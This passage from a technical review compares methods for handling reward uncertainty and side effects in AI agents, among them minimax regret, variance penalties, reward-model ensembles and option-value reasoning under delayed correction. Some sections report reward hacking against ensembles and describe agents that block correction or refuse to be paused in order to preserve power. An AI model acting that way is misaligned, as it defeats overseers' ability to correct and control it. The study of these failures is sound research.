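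Both versions outperformed two older methods, one adversarial and one risk-neutral. But Brown and colleagues measured performance across the same posterior that BROIL had optimized, rather than against a separate true objective, so the result mostly confirms that the optimizer works. The demonstrator had also visibly avoided the red cells, so they were not a wholly unknown feature.

### Counting only avoidable losses

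Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, keep the focus on the worst case but measure each policy against the best that was possible. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that fit everything the user has said so far, and let $\rho(\pi, r)$ be the total reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$. Minimax regret selects

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \max_{\pi'}\; \big[\rho(\pi', r) - \rho(\pi, r)\big].$$

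Minimax regret is less cautious than the worst-case rule, maximin, because it penalizes a plan under an objective only if another plan would have done better under that same objective. Suppose one plan scores −100 under the first possible objective and +50 under the second, while another scores −99 and 0. Maximin picks the second plan, which gives up 50 points under the second objective to gain one point under the first, where both plans score terribly. Minimax regret picks the first plan, because its largest regret is 1 and the second plan's is 50.

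Minimax regret may not be cautious enough about an unmodeled feature. Suppose the weight of lava lies somewhere between $-a$ and $+b$, and going round takes $c$ extra steps, each worth −1. Crossing can leave the robot at most $a - c$ worse off than going round, and going round can leave it at most $b + c$ worse off than crossing. If it must choose one route, it goes round only when $a > b + 2c$. With a symmetrical range it always crosses, even if lava might be worth −1,000 and the detour takes two steps, because lava might also be worth +1,000. Regan and Boutilier's planner can also choose at random, in which case it crosses about half the time. The rule uses no probabilities and has no setting for caution, so the designer can express suspicion of unfamiliar features only by setting the lower limit further from zero than the upper one.

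Regan and Boutilier's main test used 20 random decision problems with 10 states and 5 actions, which gives 50 unknown rewards per problem, each with an upper and a lower bound. The system computed a policy, asked a simulated user whether one of the rewards exceeded a certain number, tightened the bounds and repeated. They then measured true regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one under the simulated user's reward function. The minimax-regret policies beat the maximin policies by a wide margin, though the paper shows the results only as curves on a graph. With the better of two questioning strategies, the minimax-regret policies were nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions. Part of their lead over maximin came from using regret to choose the questions as well. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards, true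 regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions.

These tests favor a less cautious rule. The experimenters drew every true reward uniformly from an interval, so good surprises were as common as bad ones, and the true reward always lay within the stated bounds. The tests show that maximin wastes a lot of value under these conditions, but they don't show how minimax regret would perform if most surprises were bad.

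### Penalizing disagreement

The variance penalty that Liampas tested, the mean reward minus $k$ times the variance, also lies between the average and the minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The formula describes an opponent who can shift probability towards low rewards but incurs a penalty, which grows with $\beta$, for moving away from the posterior. When $\beta$ is very large, the opponent changes nothing and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. In between, $\tilde r$ is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, and this is exact if the posterior is Gaussian.

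With the three lava objectives, the robot crosses if $\beta$ is above about 16. At $\beta = 1$, the exact formula scores the crossing at −10.9, while the variance version scores it at −35.3, although no objective puts it below −12. This error explains how a strong variance penalty can lead a robot to choose a certain loss over a certain gain. The penalty weight $k$ depends on the units of reward because it stands for $1/(2\beta)$, and $\beta$ is an amount of reward, so a designer who rescales the rewards has to rescale $k$ as well. For an unknown feature with a mean of zero, the penalty grows with the square of the feature's spread, so doubling the agent's uncertainty roughly quadruples its aversion, while the tail average would only double it.

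*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* uses a threshold instead of a variance penalty. For each type of terrain, the method computes the entropy of the possible weights, scaled to run from 0 for a known weight to 1 when every permitted value is equally likely. If the entropy is at least $1-\epsilon$, the robot uses the lowest permitted weight, and otherwise it uses the mean. In principle this is an attractive compromise, because the robot plans for the worst only when a weight is almost unknown, and would still pick up a pot of gold that is 99 percent certain. But entropy depends only on probabilities, so the threshold treats a weight that could be −2,000 the same as one that is equally likely to be −2.

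The researchers tested this with a simulated ground robot in a village of grass, asphalt and mud. A person drove it almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. The robot then had to cover three routes with mud, five times each. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, the comparison method, left mud's weight at its starting value of 0 because the demonstrations included no mud. That made mud more attractive than grass.

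| Method | Weight on mud | Time in mud on each route | Path length on each route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, uniform prior | −0.69 | 21%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
| Cautious, informed prior | −1.25 | 6%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |
| Standard | 0 | 31%, 17%, 90% | 327, 267, 465 |

Avoiding mud made the second route more than 60 percent longer, but on the third route the cautious robot with the uniform prior took a slightly shorter path than the standard robot did.

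The threshold played no part in the robot's aversion to mud. The researchers set it at 0.99, and the entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so the robot used the mean weight every time. The permitted weights were −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5 before any demonstration. Most of the aversion under the uniform prior therefore came from a set of weights skewed toward negative values. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would have applied to mud, but also to grass, and both would have received −2. The study is good evidence that a pessimistic prior keeps a robot out of unfamiliar terrain if the robot can recognize that terrain, which it could here because the simulator supplied perfect terrain labels.

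Dividing by the uncertainty is another option. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores an action as

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of several value estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their spread, $\sigma_h$ is the spread of ratings from human annotators, and $\lambda$ sets the strictness. For a tempting reward that may be false, this works as intended. For an unmodeled feature it can do the opposite. If the mean is zero, the score stays at zero no matter how uncertain the agent is. If the mean is negative, uncertainty brings the score closer to zero. With Singha's settings and no annotators, the lava crossing, which has a mean of −2 and a spread of about 8.2, would score −0.2, so the uncertainty makes it look safer.

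In Singha's grid worlds, the agent could collect a deceptive reward of +4 at trap cells or +10 at the goal. On the largest grid, discounting cut visits to the traps by 93.6 percent over the last 100 episodes, from about 4,290 to 274, but another count for the same grid and period lists only 10 visits for the discounting agent. It is also unclear whether the agent reached the goal. On the smallest grid, its observed return of 9.1 is consistent with reaching the goal, but its true return of −4.0 is what it would receive for taking 40 steps at −0.1 each without getting there.

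The annotators were simulated too, and one of them gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the experimenter had in effect marked the traps with disagreement. The more informative result is that trap visits on the smallest grid still fell from 16.2 to 4 when the agent used only the spread of its own value estimates. But the traps were part of training throughout, so the experiment doesn't test how an agent responds to a feature that everybody had overlooked.

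### When every estimate has the same gap

For a language model trained on human feedback, the stated objective is usually a reward model, a network fitted to people's choices. To measure uncertainty, developers can train several reward models and compare their scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five networks from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times on human preferences.

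They first had to give the reward models a common zero. Preference data determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so each model can have its own zero, which makes the minimum across models meaningless. To fix this, they added a training term that pulls the scores of each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

When a single reward model picked the best of many candidate summaries, its choice beat the starting model's output 85.3 percent of the time on average. An ensemble of five reward models that shared their initial training raised this to 87.3 percent, and an ensemble whose members had separate initial training raised it to 90 percent. Combining the members' scores more cautiously than by averaging added little. Taking the minimum score was generally worse than the other rules, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

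But five kinds of exploit remained after training against an ensemble. About half of an assistant's answers were in list format, compared with about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rated these changes highly, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

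The standard method in the mud experiment shows how learners can agree about a feature missing from their evidence. If ten learners using this method had started with a weight of 0 for mud, all ten would have ended with 0. Random starting weights would have produced some disagreement, but its size would have depended on how far apart the designer set those weights, not on how bad mud might be. The reward functions sampled in Lavaland differed because the sampler was designed to cover the whole range that fit the evidence. A few networks trained in the same way on the same data may not cover that range.

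Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error common to all the judges can't be detected from their scores. Counting the shared error as part of the true quality instead would leave every score and every measure of disagreement unchanged, so nothing computed from the scores can distinguish the two cases. Adding judges doesn't help much. If the shared error and each judge's individual error both have a variance of 1, the average of five judges has an error variance of 1.2, and the average of 100 judges still has 1.01.

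They also compared several rules for combining the scores of five real judges choosing among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The minimum and an uncertainty penalty each selected a correct answer for 13 problems and the plain mean for 12, a difference well within chance. Only 3 percent of the model's answers were correct, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a clearer failure on the same kind of problem. Training against several language-model evaluators gave a smoother reward than training against one, but accuracy eventually fell while the group's reward kept rising.

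Other recent methods use a lower bound on the reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) picks the response with the highest lower confidence bound and proves that its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over an ensemble when training a language model directly on preferences. Both address uncertainty from limited data. More data of the same kind will narrow the bound even if a feature is missing from all of it.

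Penalizing novelty instead of disagreement avoids part of this problem. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward:

$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}} = \hat r - \lambda\,\lVert P - T\rVert^2,$$

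where $T$ is the representation and $P$ the prediction. A strange response loses points even if every reward model would have liked it.

On school mathematics problems, choosing by reward alone was 79.3 percent accurate at best but only 71.5 percent accurate with 512 candidates, because a larger pool contains more responses that exploit the reward model. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1 percent. On a set of reasoning tasks unlike anything the small network had trained on, accuracy was 1.7 percent with the reward alone, 11.0 percent with the penalty, and 22.1 percent when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward and chose the least unusual response. The reward model was evidently unreliable on those tasks. A rule like this will also reject responses that are unusual because they are very good.

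The network detects novelty only in features that the reward model represents. If the representation omits something, two responses that differ only in that respect get the same penalty. Yu and colleagues also tried predicting the output of a random network, which doesn't depend on what the reward model has learned. With 512 candidates, this reached at most 74.9 percent accuracy, while using the reward model's own features reached 81.0 percent in the same comparison.

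None of these studies, nor any other found for this report, removes a feature from the training of every ensemble member and then measures whether the members' scores diverge when the feature appears. The experiment would be simple to run with a feature whose true harm the experimenters know, such as unauthorized changes to a user's files.

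## Averaging over the objectives that may turn out to be right

A cautious planner protects unfamiliar things because it weighs bad possibilities more heavily than good ones. An agent that expects someone to tell it the true objective later has a different reason to protect them. It can use what it learns about those things only if they still exist, so it may leave them alone even if it maximizes its average reward.

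Suppose a vase stands in a robot's way, and walking through it saves two steps, worth 1 each. The owner is equally likely to be fond of the vase, which makes keeping it worth +10, or tired of it, which makes keeping it worth −10. If the robot will never find out which is true, keeping the vase is worth 0 on average, so the robot walks through it. But if the owner will tell the robot tomorrow, it can keep the vase today and throw it out if she dislikes it. An intact vase is then worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, or 5 on average. This is more than the 2 saved by walking through it, so the robot goes around.

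Economists call the gain from this kind of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, traces the idea to work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry in 1974. In its main example, someone can clear a forest for farmland, which brings a known return, or leave it standing in case it turns out to contain valuable genetic information. Because clearing the forest is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile even for a decision maker who is indifferent to risk, but only if someone might later learn what the forest is worth.

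### A game in which the objective arrives late

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, apply this reasoning to an agent and its designer. They model the problem as an assistance game, in which the two share a reward function that only the designer knows. The agent has a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the possible reward functions. The designer does nothing until a random moment, then reveals the whole true reward function. The timing doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, and the agent can't learn anything about the reward beforehand. The agent is like an Uber driver without a passenger, who waits where many likely customers are close by.

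Once the agent knows the true reward, it should simply pursue it. The difficulty is what to do before then. Turner and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the value of a policy $\pi$ for this waiting period is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\pi}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{i}\,\bar R(s_i) \;+\; \gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s_t)\big]\right].$$

Here $t$ is the step at which the designer corrects the agent, $\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions, and $V^*_R(s_t)$ is the most the agent can earn from $s_t$ onward if $R$ is the true reward. The result follows because the agent's behaviour before the correction can't depend on which reward is true, so only $\bar R$ matters for those steps. After the correction, the agent follows the best policy for the reward it has learned, so its expected future reward is the average of $V^*_R(s_t)$ over the possible reward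 functions.

The agent is careful because the average of the best totals under each objective is not the same as the best total under the average objective. While the vase is whole, the average objective gives it a value of 0, but the average of the two best totals is 5.

Turner and colleagues write the second term in terms of POWER, a measure from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). POWER is the agent's average ability to pursue the objectives in $\mathcal{D}$, rescaled and excluding the current state's reward. That earlier paper proves that keeping options open tends to increase POWER.

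### The weight on a lost option

Problems with hidden information are generally intractable to solve exactly, but this one reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process if the designer has the same chance $p$ of speaking at every step. The agent can then plan with the reward

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s'_i) - V^*_R(s_i)\big]$$

and a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $s'_i$ is the baseline state. (If the baseline involves chance, the formula averages over that too.) The weight on lost options is the odds that the correction comes at any given step. It is about 0.01 for $p = 0.01$ and exactly 1 for $p = 0.5$.

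These weights exaggerate the difference between the two agents, because an agent incurs the deduction at every step until the correction, and one that expects a long wait incurs a small deduction many times. If an agent destroys an option in its first move, the total deduction is the option's later value multiplied by $p\gamma/(1-(1-p)\gamma)$. The table uses $\gamma = 0.996$, the discount factor in the experiments of Turner and colleagues.

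| Chance of correction per step | Average wait | Weight $p/(1-p)$ | Total deduction, as a share of the option's later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.0101 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.0010 | 0.20 |

Both the weight and the total deduction fall to zero as $p$ does. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same game, mistakenly states that the weight rises to infinity, and concludes that an agent should be more conservative the later it expects to be corrected. In fact, an agent that expects correction only in the distant future has less reason to protect options.

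The formula resembles attainable utility preservation, with the odds of correction in place of the penalty strength $\lambda$, but it has no absolute value bars, so the agent earns a bonus for gaining abilities, and a gain under one objective can offset a loss under another. The baseline doesn't affect the agent's choices either, because nothing the agent does can change $V^*_R(s'_i)$, and any other baseline policy would lead to the same behaviour. In attainable utility preservation, both the bars and the baseline affect what the agent does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived any existing penalty as a solution to their game, and that choosing these components remains "more of an art than a science".

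### A thousand random objectives

Turner and colleagues then used the game to evaluate attainable utility preservation in two grid worlds. In one, the agent could irreversibly push a box into a corner on its way to a goal, and in the other, it could bump into a person pacing back and forth. They trained one agent on the stated objective alone and a second with the penalty added, using 20 random auxiliary rewards. They let each agent act for ten steps, then assumed that it learned the true objective and pursued it perfectly. An agent's score was its true reward over the first ten steps plus the highest total it could still earn.

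They scored both agents on 1,000 random objectives, each giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. They also scored them on the intended objective, which gave +1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect, and on its exact inverse. Positive differences in the table favour the agent with the penalty.

| | Box | Pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| Random objectives on which the penalized agent did better | 78% | 49% |
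| Mean difference, random objectives | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference, random objectives | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference under the intended objective | 472 | 495 |
| Difference under the inverse | −2 | −20 |

At this discount factor, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 250, so the average advantage in the box world is about 6 percent of the maximum return under any random objective. A penalty of 2 at every step adds up to 500, and the plain agent lost nearly that much under the intended objective by causing damage it couldn't undo. Under the inverse objective, which rewards the damage, the penalized agent lost very little, because it could still push the box into the corner after step 10 and so missed only a few steps of reward. As in the vase example, waiting loses far less reward than a wrong irreversible act.

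Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why the result for the pacing person differs. A random objective is as likely to reward the aftermath of a collision as the situation before it, so the collision lowers the agent's average prospects only to the extent that it leaves the agent with fewer or worse options. Here it seems to have made little difference to those options. If so, an agent that really believed in this distribution of objectives would have almost no reason to avoid the person.

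The experiment also doesn't test the agent that the theorem recommends, because the experimenters trained neither agent on the reward derived from the game. In another run, they removed the absolute value bars from the penalty and saw the same behaviour before the correction. As printed, that version penalizes gains in ability and rewards losses, the opposite of what the theorem recommends. Either the formula has the wrong sign or these two worlds are too simple to show that the sign matters. The scores are good evidence that avoiding these two side effects leaves an agent easier to correct, but weak evidence about which penalty does this best.

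### Broad and narrow distributions

The game implies that an irreversibility penalty should weight each option by the probability that the option will turn out to matter, multiplied by how much it would matter. Giving every option equal weight therefore assumes that this product is the same for all of them, which may be false.

In the room with a vase and a skirting board, a value-neutral penalty deducts 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0.5 for scratching the board. If the penalty represents expected future tasks, these numbers imply that half of all future requests will need an intact vase and half will need an unscratched board. If 30 percent of requests will in fact involve the vase and one in a thousand the state of the board, the expected losses are 0.3 and 0.001. Changing only the distribution over objectives has made the penalty value-weighted. The value-neutral and value-weighted penalties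 are therefore two ends of a range that runs from a very broad distribution to a narrow one.

Turner and colleagues note that the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues, which makes all tasks equally likely, is approximately a special case of the game. Apart from its absolute value and baseline, attainable utility preservation with random auxiliary rewards roughly corresponds to an even broader distribution over whole reward functions.

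A completely uninformative distribution, however, gives the agent no reason to do its task before the correction. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.5 everywhere, so the agent should spend the whole time gathering options. The designer needs a distribution whose average follows the stated objective and whose spread covers what that objective left out. Inverse reward design produces a posterior of roughly this kind, narrow for grass and broad for lava. An agent could use that posterior as $\mathcal{D}$ and be careful with untested features without treating every scratch as a loss, provided that its prior already gave more weight to vases than to scratches. Turner and colleagues don't test this combination.

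Economic theory offers some support for interpreting option-keeping as averaging. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a set of options and later pick one item from it. Someone who books a restaurant that serves both fish and steak, rather than one that serves only fish or only steak, may be unsure what they will want tomorrow. Kreps proved that, under suitable conditions, anyone who never prefers a smaller set to a larger one that contains it behaves as if uncertain about their future tastes.

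But Gorno and Natenzon (2018) prove, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, that any such preference for keeping options open could equally come from extreme pessimism about one's future tastes. So we can't tell from this preference alone whether an agent averages over objectives or plans for the worst of them. The two kinds of agent differ in how they trade one option against another.

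### When no correction comes

The game depends on the designer eventually revealing the true objective. Turner and colleagues show that as the expected wait grows without limit, the agent can't do better than maximize the average reward. It then treats lava exactly as a risk-neutral robot that gets no later information would.

Even a prompt correction can come too late. In the earlier lava example, the robot receives the lava's reward, good or bad, on the way. A later correction can't change that reward, so an averaging robot still takes the short route. It would avoid the lava if falling in destroyed the robot, because it could then do nothing useful after the correction. Option value protects things that will matter later, such as vases and working robots, but it doesn't protect people from harm that is over before anyone can object.

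The correction in the game is also unrealistically complete, because the designer reveals the value of every state. Alice can't reveal her opinion of lava if she still hasn't thought of it. If she only corrects the mistakes she notices, an agent that assumes full correction will keep some options open for instructions that never arrive, and will take her silence about others to mean that they need no correction.

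Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can't influence the timing, but a real agent may be able to delay the designer or change what she wants. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, review the classical theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, and note that it can fail when actions change the probabilities of the states the agent is trying to learn about. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change during the game, but its guarantees hold only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences respond to the play.

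### When the distribution is wrong

The averaging agent protects an option only to the extent that the option matters under its distribution over objectives. If none of its possible objectives involves the widow's bath water, it will kick over the bucket even if it expects to be corrected soon. Turner and colleagues accept that the distribution is hard to specify. They see existing penalties as ways to get reasonable behaviour without depending heavily on which distribution is chosen, but leave the proof to later work.

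London and Mohseni offer a partial answer for considerations that nobody has thought of. They prove that an agent with unsettled values should expect to gain by refining them before it acts, even if it can't yet say which distinctions it will discover. In their example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realize that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. The theorem assumes that the agent's present valuation of each act equals the average valuation it expects to reach after reflection. A stated objective that gives every side effect a weight of zero probably violates this assumption, because unrequested changes tend to be bad on average, as Amodei and colleagues argue. An agent that knew this should lower its valuation of acts with side effects before it reflects.

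The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. If the same is true for agents, a designer may gain more from improving the distribution over objectives than from refining the formula that uses it.

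Averaging depends especially on estimates of rare disasters. Suppose an action gains 1 under 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely objectives and loses 1,000 under the other. Its average is about +0.9, so the agent takes it. This is the right decision if the numbers are right, and a loss nobody would accept at those odds should be given a larger number. But the agent can't check the numbers. If the true chance of the bad objective were one in 500, the same action would lose about 1 on average, and development on maps without the relevant feature can't show which chance is correct. The odds also don't even out over many decisions, because the designer has only one true objective. If it is the bad one, every repetition of the action loses another 1,000.

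### Whose options the agent protects

Like attainable utility preservation, averaging protects the agent's own abilities, not people's. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares its surroundings with people may prevent them from correcting it, or move so far away that they can't easily reach it.

The agent that took the sushi off the conveyor belt had an incentive of this kind. Krakovna and colleagues calculate the strength of this incentive in a world with two states, where the first turns into the second by default and the change cannot be reversed. An agent rewarded only for its ability to do future tasks will prevent the change unless the second state is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as likely to be the goal as the first, which is 100 times as likely when $\gamma = 0.99$. Using a baseline policy to remove this incentive departs from pure averaging, which gives no reason to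 ignore tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure people's options directly. They use a model of how people behave to estimate the discounted probability that a person would attain each goal they might have, so the agent needs no information about which goal the person actually has. They then raise each probability to a power greater than 1 (they suggest 2) and take the logarithm of the sum. Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has three bits of power. With an exponent of 2, four goals that each have an even chance of being attained together count only as much as one certain goal.

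Heitzig and Potham average over goals, but they don't treat people's losses as interchangeable. Their formula for combining the power $I_h$ of each person $h$ is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

With $\xi = 1$, two people with three bits each give a total of 2. If one has six bits and the other none, the total is slightly below 0, and no further gain for the first person can raise it above 0. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions they consider desirable and leave testing at scale to a companion paper.

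It also matters how many people the agent takes into account. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's influence over the future in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than under a reference assistant in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds. An assistant could, for example, block the bystander's way with a box even though none of its goals concerned the bystander. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, so cramped maps alone don't explain the losses.

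An agent that takes everyone into account still has an interest in its own survival. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) analyses an agent that tries to increase the combined power of the people around it, and finds that it may sometimes manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused. It would do so only when it calculated that this would increase their combined power, but a pause is meant partly to let people correct errors in that calculation.

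## Guarding against the worst loss among possible value functions

An agent that averages over possible objectives protects an option in proportion to its estimate of the chance that the option matters, and it can do little to check that estimate. Giving bad possibilities extra weight, as the robots in Lavaland do, makes the agent depend less on the estimate. But the Lavaland robots avoid contact with uncertain things even when the contact would do no lasting damage.

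Suppose a robot finds an unfamiliar box in a corridor. It can push the box onto a rug, where the box's owner can fetch it in two extra steps, or into a corner, where nobody can get it out. Inverse reward design might give each possible objective a weight for every step spent pushing an unfamiliar object. If each push takes one step and the lowest sampled weight is −10, both plans lose 10 in the worst case. Krakovna and colleagues note that inverse reward design helps prevent some side effects but provides no way to quantify them.

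The agent can distinguish the two pushes by considering what people can still do afterwards. If the owner needs the box, she loses two steps when it is left on the rug and the box's entire value when it is jammed in the corner. If she doesn't need it, she loses nothing either way. Uncertainty about the objective becomes an irreversibility penalty when the agent measures, under each candidate value function, how much its action has reduced what is still achievable.

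### A loss, a distribution and a rule

The proposed compromise needs a reference point for measuring losses, a probability distribution over value functions, and a rule for turning many possible losses into one penalty. Together they give the reward

$$r(s,a) - \beta\;\rho_{V\sim P}\Big[\max\big(0,\; V(s_{\text{ref}}) - V(s')\big)\Big].$$

As before, $r$ is the stated objective and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The state after the action is $s'$, and the reference state is $s_{\text{ref}}$. $P$ is the agent's distribution over candidate value functions. The rule $\rho$ could be the mean, the tail average or the maximum. The comparison with zero discards gains, so an improvement under one candidate can't offset a loss under another.

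The two kinds of penalty that the compromise is meant to lie between are both special cases of this formula. It reduces to relative reachability when there is one value function for reaching each state, all of them are equally probable, and $\rho$ is the mean. If $P$ puts all its probability on the true value function, the result is a value-weighted penalty. A pessimistic compromise uses a $P$ that is broad but not uniform and a $\rho$ that emphasizes large losses.

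Several existing methods contain parts of this approach. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed an early worst-case version in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They compare the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. The penalty is the largest absolute difference between the two worlds under any utility function in a large set, so it counts improvements as well as losses. They also cap the reward for the task but not the penalty, to prevent the AI from accepting an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous reward.

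*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing for one step, counts only the losses, and averages them across several value functions. This makes the method risk-neutral, because a severe loss under one function counts no more than the same total loss spread over many.

### Three rewards and a doll

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues place the value functions in other people's hands. In their model, one agent finishes its task and then other people use the same place. The agent has a finite set of value functions, which may belong to different people or represent different guesses about one person. When it finishes, it receives its own reward plus a bonus that depends on the final state $s'$. They propose three versions of the bonus:

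$$\sum_V P(V)\,V(s'), \qquad \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s'), \qquad \sum_V P(V)\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big).$$

The average reward is the mean value of the final state across the candidate value functions. The worst-case reward is the lowest value that any candidate with non-zero probability assigns to the final state. The no-negative-change reward compares the final state with the starting state $s_0$ and does not count improvements.

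In an experiment with a doll, the choice of reward affects where the first agent leaves the doll for the others. Six agents enter a grid from different doors, one after another. Each agent's goal is to play with the doll and leave by its own door, and it loses a point for every step. With the average reward, the first agent leaves the doll near most of the doors. With the worst-case reward, it leaves the doll where the distance to the farthest agent is smallest. With the no-negative-change reward, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make the sixth agent worse off.

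As a simple numerical example, suppose five people enter a corridor at squares 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the doll starts at square 8.

| Doll left at square | Average distance | Longest distance | Anyone farther away than before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 8 | Yes |
| 5 | 3.8 | 5 | Yes |
| 8 | 5.6 | 8 | No |

The average reward is highest at square 2, the worst-case reward at square 5 and the no-negative-change reward at square 8. The no-negative-change rule avoids every loss, but it leaves four people with a long walk that the agent could have shortened. It is the only one of the three rules that protects the existing arrangement.

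The worst-case reward has a weakness that doesn't show up in the doll example: it compares the values of final states, not the losses the agent causes. Suppose one candidate gives a room a value of 0 with a vase in it and −50 without, while another gives the room −1,000 either way. The lowest value is −1,000 whether or not the vase breaks, so the agent will break it to save a single step. Relative to the starting state, breaking the vase causes a loss of 50 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, so penalizing the larger loss protects the vase. None of the three rewards therefore quite matches the compromise, which applies a pessimistic rule to losses.

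In a second set of experiments, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested whether it helps to consider other people's abilities as well as their goals. After preparing food with peanuts, an agent could clean the kitchen in one step or disinfect it in two. The next cook was allergic to peanuts. An agent that imagined doing the next job itself chose to clean, so the cook couldn't start, while an agent that used the cook's value function disinfected. In another kitchen, a tall agent put the salt on the top shelf when it imagined needing the salt itself, and on a lower shelf when it considered a shorter successor. This answers part of the complaint that irreversibility penalties protect the agent's abilities instead of people's. But the agent knew the next person's value function for certain in these experiments, so they don't test how well the rules handle uncertainty.

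### Where the value functions come from

In the experiments, the researchers got the other agents' value functions by training those agents beforehand. A household robot can't learn this way about the people who will use the kitchen tomorrow. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't addressed how to acquire, represent or compute with a realistic distribution. They mention watching the environment, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources but don't develop any of them. In the published version, they warn that an inaccurate distribution could encourage harmful behaviour.

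*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same three rules to pluralistic alignment, the problem of making an AI system respect people whose values differ. Its example is a robot chef in a student kitchen that has to clean up, avoid contaminating food and leave some milk for others. The gap remains because the paper again assumes the set of value functions and their probabilities.

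The 2024 paper repeats a fairness rule from *Be Considerate*, in which the agent averages over its guesses about each person and then looks at whoever is worst off. It adds other options, such as giving more weight to people with lower expected returns. This kind of fairness differs from pessimism about a single person's values. If Alice probably doesn't mind losing a bucket but might mind terribly, a rule that averages over guesses about Alice before comparing her with Bob will hide the chance that she minds terribly. To guard against unmodeled features, an agent has to apply its caution before averaging.

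### The bucket with probabilities

The dispute over the bucket by the pool was about whether a penalty that uses no information about people's wishes can distinguish tap water from bath water that a widow treasures. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the water is ordinary and losing it does no harm, a 9 percent chance that somebody balanced its salts and losing it does 5 units of harm, and a 1 percent chance that it is the widow's and losing it does 100 units of harm. Kicking the bucket over brings the same gain in all three cases, and the penalty strength is 1.

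The average loss is

$$0.90 \times 0 + 0.09 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1.45.$$

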